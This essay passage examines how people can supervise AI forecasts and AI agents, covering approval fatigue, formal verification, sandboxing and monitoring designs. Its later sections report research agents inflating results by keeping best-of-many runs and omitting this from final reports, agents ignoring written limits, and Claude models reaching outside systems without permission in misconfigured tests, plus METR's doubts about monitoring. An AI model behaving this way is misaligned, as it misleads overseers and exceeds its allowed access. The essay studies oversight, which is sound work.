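Human forecasters can have information that the machine lacks. Brown argues that an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. It can go without this information for hours. For example, the noon run of the main American physics model finishes about an hour after the forecast it is meant to inform. The forecaster has to use an adjusted version of an earlier run, but may already have fresh readings from an aircraft inside the storm. In the chest X-ray study, the clinical history made radiologists more accurate, and the AI did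 not have it.

The objection is that people can often give the machine what they know and let it make the prediction. Aircraft data already go to both the models and the forecasters. In September 2025, when Hurricane Humberto and the storm that became Imelda were close together, the NHC sent an aircraft around both on the same flight to collect more data for the models. This reason for having a person make the prediction is weaker still if the machine can request the information it needs, as MAI-DxO does. Speed also weakens it, since DeepMind's model can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute.

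This reason is strongest when the fact is too new or too unusual for the machine to take into account before somebody has to act. Even then, the person should be able to name the fact. "The leg is broken" is a good reason to overrule a prediction, but a general feeling that this case is different usually isn't.

**Values and responsibility.** Turchi and colleagues class weather forecasting as a relatively well-defined problem, unlike city planning, where people dispute what the problem is. Evacuating a city combines both kinds of problem. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 possible versions of a storm. If 120 of them brought hurricane winds to a county, the forecast chance of those winds there would be 12%. Whether to evacuate depends on how bad a needless evacuation is compared with leaving people in the storm's path.

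Under the rule for acting at the last useful moment, an official who considers failing to evacuate when necessary nine times as bad as evacuating unnecessarily should order an evacuation if the chance that it will be needed is above 10%. One who considers it four times as bad should do so only if the chance is above 20%. At 12% they disagree, although both accept the forecast completely. Neither a more accurate model nor more experience would settle the disagreement, because neither can show how much a frightening, expensive and unnecessary journey matters compared with a neighbour drowning. Residents can vote an official, but not a model, out of office for getting this balance wrong.

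Responsibility is a weaker reason to keep a human involved when the person only signs the result. Ben Green objected that an overseer can take the blame without having had any real chance to catch the error. People may also cite responsibility to keep a prediction task they do badly. An official can be responsible for an evacuation without drawing the storm's track by hand.

People also do not always have to make value judgements during the event. The county could set its threshold in June, after an unhurried public debate, and let software apply it in October. This advance instruction would treat similar storms alike regardless of which official was on duty. Someone would still need to be able to override it, for example if the only bridge out of the county had closed that morning.

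## Supervising AI software agents

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. A programmer who gives an agent a task, like a county that sets its evacuation threshold in June, can't foresee everything that will come up later. But most software work can wait, unlike a hurricane evacuation, so people can largely choose when and how closely to check the agent's work.

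### Where a person can step in

Suppose a company wants its online shop to pay refunds automatically. With a coding agent, the work might go like this:

1. Someone writes a specification, which states what the program should do: refund any order that a customer returns within 30 days.
2. The agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan, which the person can approve or change.
3. The agent edits files and runs commands. The person can approve each step, or watch and interrupt.
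4. The agent discovers that some customers' cards have expired. It can ask what to do about them or decide by itself.
5. The agent tests the program, corrects what fails and reports that the job is done. Someone reviews the result before any real money moves.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the later decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges. Each instruction led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 2,400 words of output.

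People who knew more about the task got more done per instruction. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. People with intermediate knowledge or better ended 28% to 33% of their sessions in success supported by some hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15% for novices. Knowing how to program mattered much less, and people outside software succeeded nearly as often as those in it. An accountant who had never used the programming language but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce counted as an expert.

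Claude rated both the person's expertise and the outcome by reading the transcript, so someone who writes precise instructions may look more expert and more successful than they are. The figures also leave out sessions that ran without anyone present, a substantial share of the total.

### Writing faster than anyone can read

The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study from February 2026. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

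Even a short turn can produce more than a person would want to read, and the output of a long project can be too much for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days. A person reading 400 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year would need almost 22 years to read it all.

The same gap exists in computer security. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as serious. When the company published these figures, people had carefully checked 1,752 of the serious ones, or 28%. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes that finding flaws is now easy to do in parallel, and that verifying, ranking and fixing them is the slow part.

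Code reviewers have more time than pilots to make a decision, because the company can usually delay a program's release. Security flaws are more urgent, since an attacker may find one before it is fixed. Unread code also builds up whenever agents write faster than people review, like the queue of robotaxi requests, and managers who bought an agent to save time will not want to wait 22 years for people to read it all.

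### Why approval becomes routine

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 93. To test for carelessness, someone would have to insert a few harmful requests and count how many are approved. People can still get into the habit of approving requests without checking them, because after 300 harmless commands they expect the next one to be harmless too, and a single command often looks fine even when it is part of a bad plan.

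Many people eventually turn off approval requests. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they do so especially during complex tasks. They move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

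Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one when the request appears and has little need to interrupt, so the extra interruptions should not be read as closer supervision. Growing trust may also not be the whole reason for the change. The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more than others did from the start.

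If an agent takes ten actions in a 45-second turn, the person watching has an average of 4.5 seconds for each, which is too little time to notice, understand and stop a bad command. Watching works better for spotting that a 40-minute run is heading in the wrong direction.

The agent can also stop to ask for help. Claude Code does so twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. These requests use the person's attention well because they direct it to the points where the agent is unsure. However, they do little against surprises, because the agent has to detect a problem before it can ask about it. In the refund example, an agent that doesn't account for expired cards will never ask about them.

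### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A reviewer who reads or tests code gets incomplete information. Tests show only that a program works on the inputs tried. Formal verification provides much more certainty because it proves mathematically that the program meets its specification for every input in a stated range.

The person doesn't have to read the proof, because a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if any is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI very well, because the checker will reject any nonsense the AI writes and the agent will have to try again. The checker is short and has itself been verified, so it is extremely hard to get an invalid proof past it.

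Such proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary software. The best-known one covers seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published with the company Theorem in October, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the proofs are a billion lines long.

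The proofs give a narrow but useful guarantee about 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into one of the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program will finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

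Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, so the specification needed little debate. But it leaves out nearly everything the libraries are meant to do, so an image library could pass even if it turned every photograph upside down.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Once the proof is reliable, people have to judge whether the specification is right. Suppose the specification for the refund program requires only that no single payment exceed what the customer paid. A program that wrongly denies every refund could be proven to meet it. If the company adds that every valid return must get a refund, a program that wrongly pays each refund twice could still be proven to meet the specification, because neither payment exceeds the original price.

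*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two gaps that a checker can't close. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest, but their examples are convincing.

One gap is between a program and its mathematical model. When a team asked Claude to model a particular piece of database software, it produced something close to the textbook version, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual code. Models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the program. Anthropic and Theorem narrowed this gap by proving properties of the compiled code, which is what the processor runs, though they still had to trust their models of the processor and Linux.

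The other gap is between the specification and what people want. In one test, researchers gave software a deliberately false claim to translate into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The software declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

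Errors like this are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the computer accepted 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. A second AI can catch some faulty specifications, but in a further study the AI judges missed a quarter of them.

How much work this leaves for people depends on the task. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original and ignore nearly all of the 13 million lines. A shop's refund policy is longer, has exceptions and changes every year. Someone who knows the business has to read the policy's specification, and the accountant from the Claude Code data might do this better than a programmer.

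### Inventing a training method

AI agents can now do large tasks that have a clear test of success. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. This would take people weeks, but the task is well structured because the original program determines what the copy should do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced the failures more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. The result is strong, but it depended on people first deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them.

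However, a clear measure isn't always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a new way to train an AI model further after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, in which the model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had never seen this method, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

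Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still fell short of the human method.

The agents' reports matter most for supervision. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their notes show they knew this would inflate the results. In their final reports, Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing and Sol didn't mention it. If a method has no effect and its scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A supervisor who read only the final report would see a small success, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

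### Six days and two rejected papers

Research is harder to supervise when no single score defines success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for AI use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would grade conference submissions.

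The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is a very small sample, although a second model given one of the questions failed in much the same way.

More time would hardly have helped the agents, because they finished with hours to spare. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their budget. Their AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and carrying on.

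A person could have stepped in at hour ten, read the reviews and told the agent to start again. The study did not test this, but because the commands were fine, it seems a better use of an hour than approving them.

### Judging which ideas are good

Agents are also bad at choosing between research ideas. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about such proposals.

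When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The differences between models may not mean much, because random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Even the best model in August was barely distinguishable from chance. The newer models write far better code than their predecessors, but there is no sign that their judgement of proposals has also improved.

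*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers later published by human researchers in the same fields. The AI fell well short, more in turning directions into concrete approaches than in finding the directions people pursue. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same pattern in their agents, which proposed directions much like the authors' own but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets. In *rTaste* (2026), the four larger models did fairly well at proposing cheap first experiments but were worse at judging their own proposals.

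AI judges also agree less with people than people do with each other. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) measured agreement with a human panel using Kendall's tau, as the lumberjack studies did. Individual human reviewers scored 0.57, while the best AI judge, GPT-4.1, scored 0.42. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but the *TASTE* rerun gives little reason to expect newer ones to do much better.

A supervisor should check the experimental plan as well as the topic, because a sensible topic is weak evidence of a sensible plan. People may not keep this advantage for long. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

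### Four designs on the same thousand actions

Most proposals for supervising agents try to use less of a person's attention, or to focus it on the actions that matter most. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day. Ten are harmful, and 20 can't be undone, including two of the harmful ones. A person recognises 30% of harmful actions when spending 10 seconds on each action, and 80% when spending three minutes. Review software flags 30 actions before they happen, including eight of the ten harmful ones.

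| Design | Person's time | Harmful actions recognised, of 10 | Irreversible harm prevented, of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything, 10 seconds each | 2.8 hours | 3 | 0.6 |
| Approve only the 20 irreversible actions | 1 hour | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Check 50 actions at random afterwards | 2.5 hours | 0.4 | 0 |
| Check the 30 that software flags | 1.5 hours | 6.4 | 1.3 |

These figures are averages and the catch rates are invented, so the table can't show which design is best for a real agent. But it shows that approving every action can take the most time and still stop less irreversible harm than a few careful approvals. A company could also combine designs, for instance by having people review both flagged and irreversible actions.

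**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** follows from the expected-loss rule, because a needless pause does little harm, while a payment to the wrong account may lose a lot of money. The evidence is indirect. Approval fatigue is a good reason to ask less often, but it doesn't show that people read the remaining requests carefully. This approach also requires a way to recognise which actions are irreversible. A deleted file can be restored only if there is a backup, and the delete command looks the same either way.

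**Advance limits** require no human attention while the agent runs. One example is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can't reach certain files or the internet. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to reconfigure the sandbox for each new ability. The limit has to be one the agent can't ignore. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents disregarded written rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

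Technical limits can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were misconfigured. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to outside systems without permission. People therefore need to test the sandbox before they rely on it.

**Sampling** is better for measuring a problem than for stopping it. If people check actions at random,

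**chance of seeing no harmful action = (1 − share of harmful actions) ^ number checked**

If 1% of the agent's actions are harmful and the supervisor checks 50, the chance of finding no harmful ones is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If 10% are harmful, the chance falls to half a percent, so sampling would quickly reveal an agent that often goes wrong.

Checking a sample of a model's findings can show roughly how many of them are right. People checked 1,752 of the 6,202 security flaws that the model had rated serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as rated. Anthropic therefore estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be both real and serious. That estimate is reasonable if the checked flaws were typical of the rest, but it would be too high if people had started with the most obvious ones.

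**Automated review with referral to people** is the only one of these designs that can look at everything. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, an earlier and much smaller search had missed one of the four, and people can't read 481 million records to find out what the larger search missed.

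The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both are the same model. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, however, the AI reviewers found many of the problems the agents had not dealt with. The setup lacked a rule for sending the case to a person after, say, the fifth rejection.

### METR's doubts about monitoring

AI companies also use automated review to watch for agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action before it happens. Monitoring after the fact can lead to repair but can't prevent an irreversible action.

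In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or the models' training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

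The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reasoning still gives little comfort to anyone who relies on monitoring, because limited capability is the one protection that disappears as the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

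Monitoring is still worthwhile because it finds ordinary mistakes and produces the records people need for repair. A company could test its monitoring by planting harmful actions and counting how many are caught, just as a hospital could test its nurses with past cases. The company would still need to consider whether the planted actions resemble those of a capable agent trying to avoid detection.

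### Work that belongs to institutions

Better agents and better monitoring might not be enough to automate everything on a computer. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some digital work will stay human because it is bound up with institutions such as law, professional practice and social norms. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge that people gain from experience. Li names five characteristics of such work:

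- Its consequences can't be undone, as when a judge publishes a sentence.
- Its main difficulty lies between people, as in winning trust.
- Its rules are vague or disputed.
- Opponents adapt to whatever the machine does.
- A particular person has to answer for the outcome.

Li expects tasks with at least three of these to take longest to automate. In one example close to software, a bank wants to know whether its new lending program complies with a law against "unjustified disparate impact" on protected groups. The law doesn't define the phrase, and there are more than thirty measures of fairness, many of which contradict each other. An agent could calculate all of them, write flawless code for any one, and prove that the code meets it. But the bank's compliance officer still has to decide which measure the law requires and certify the result.

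Li explains this using the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty and equivocality. Uncertainty is a lack of information, so more data can reduce it, but more data doesn't settle equivocality, in which people interpret the same information in conflicting ways. The disagreement between the official who would evacuate at a 10% risk and the one who would wait for 20% is an example of equivocality.

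For such work, Li rejects the usual arrangement in which the AI recommends and a person approves. To judge the recommendation, the reviewer has to redo the whole task while under pressure to accept what is already on the screen. Li would have the person lead and the AI supply analysis and drafts. Claude Code's users already work somewhat like this, since they make most of the decisions about what to build.

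Li's argument is persuasive about disputed goals but weaker elsewhere. Li offers no new experiments, yet calls the category permanent. Adaptive opponents are a doubtful reason to keep people on a task, because an opponent who changes tactics every minute leaves people less time to respond. Li also uses spam filtering on both sides of the argument, first as a job that AI does well and later as a case of opponents who adapt to every method of detection.

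Rules require an accountable person, but people can change those rules. Li notes that simple tax preparation has largely moved to machines, though someone still has to sign the return. The compliance officer can do more than sign if the agent presents three defensible readings of the law, shows the program each would require and the customers each would exclude, and lets the officer choose.
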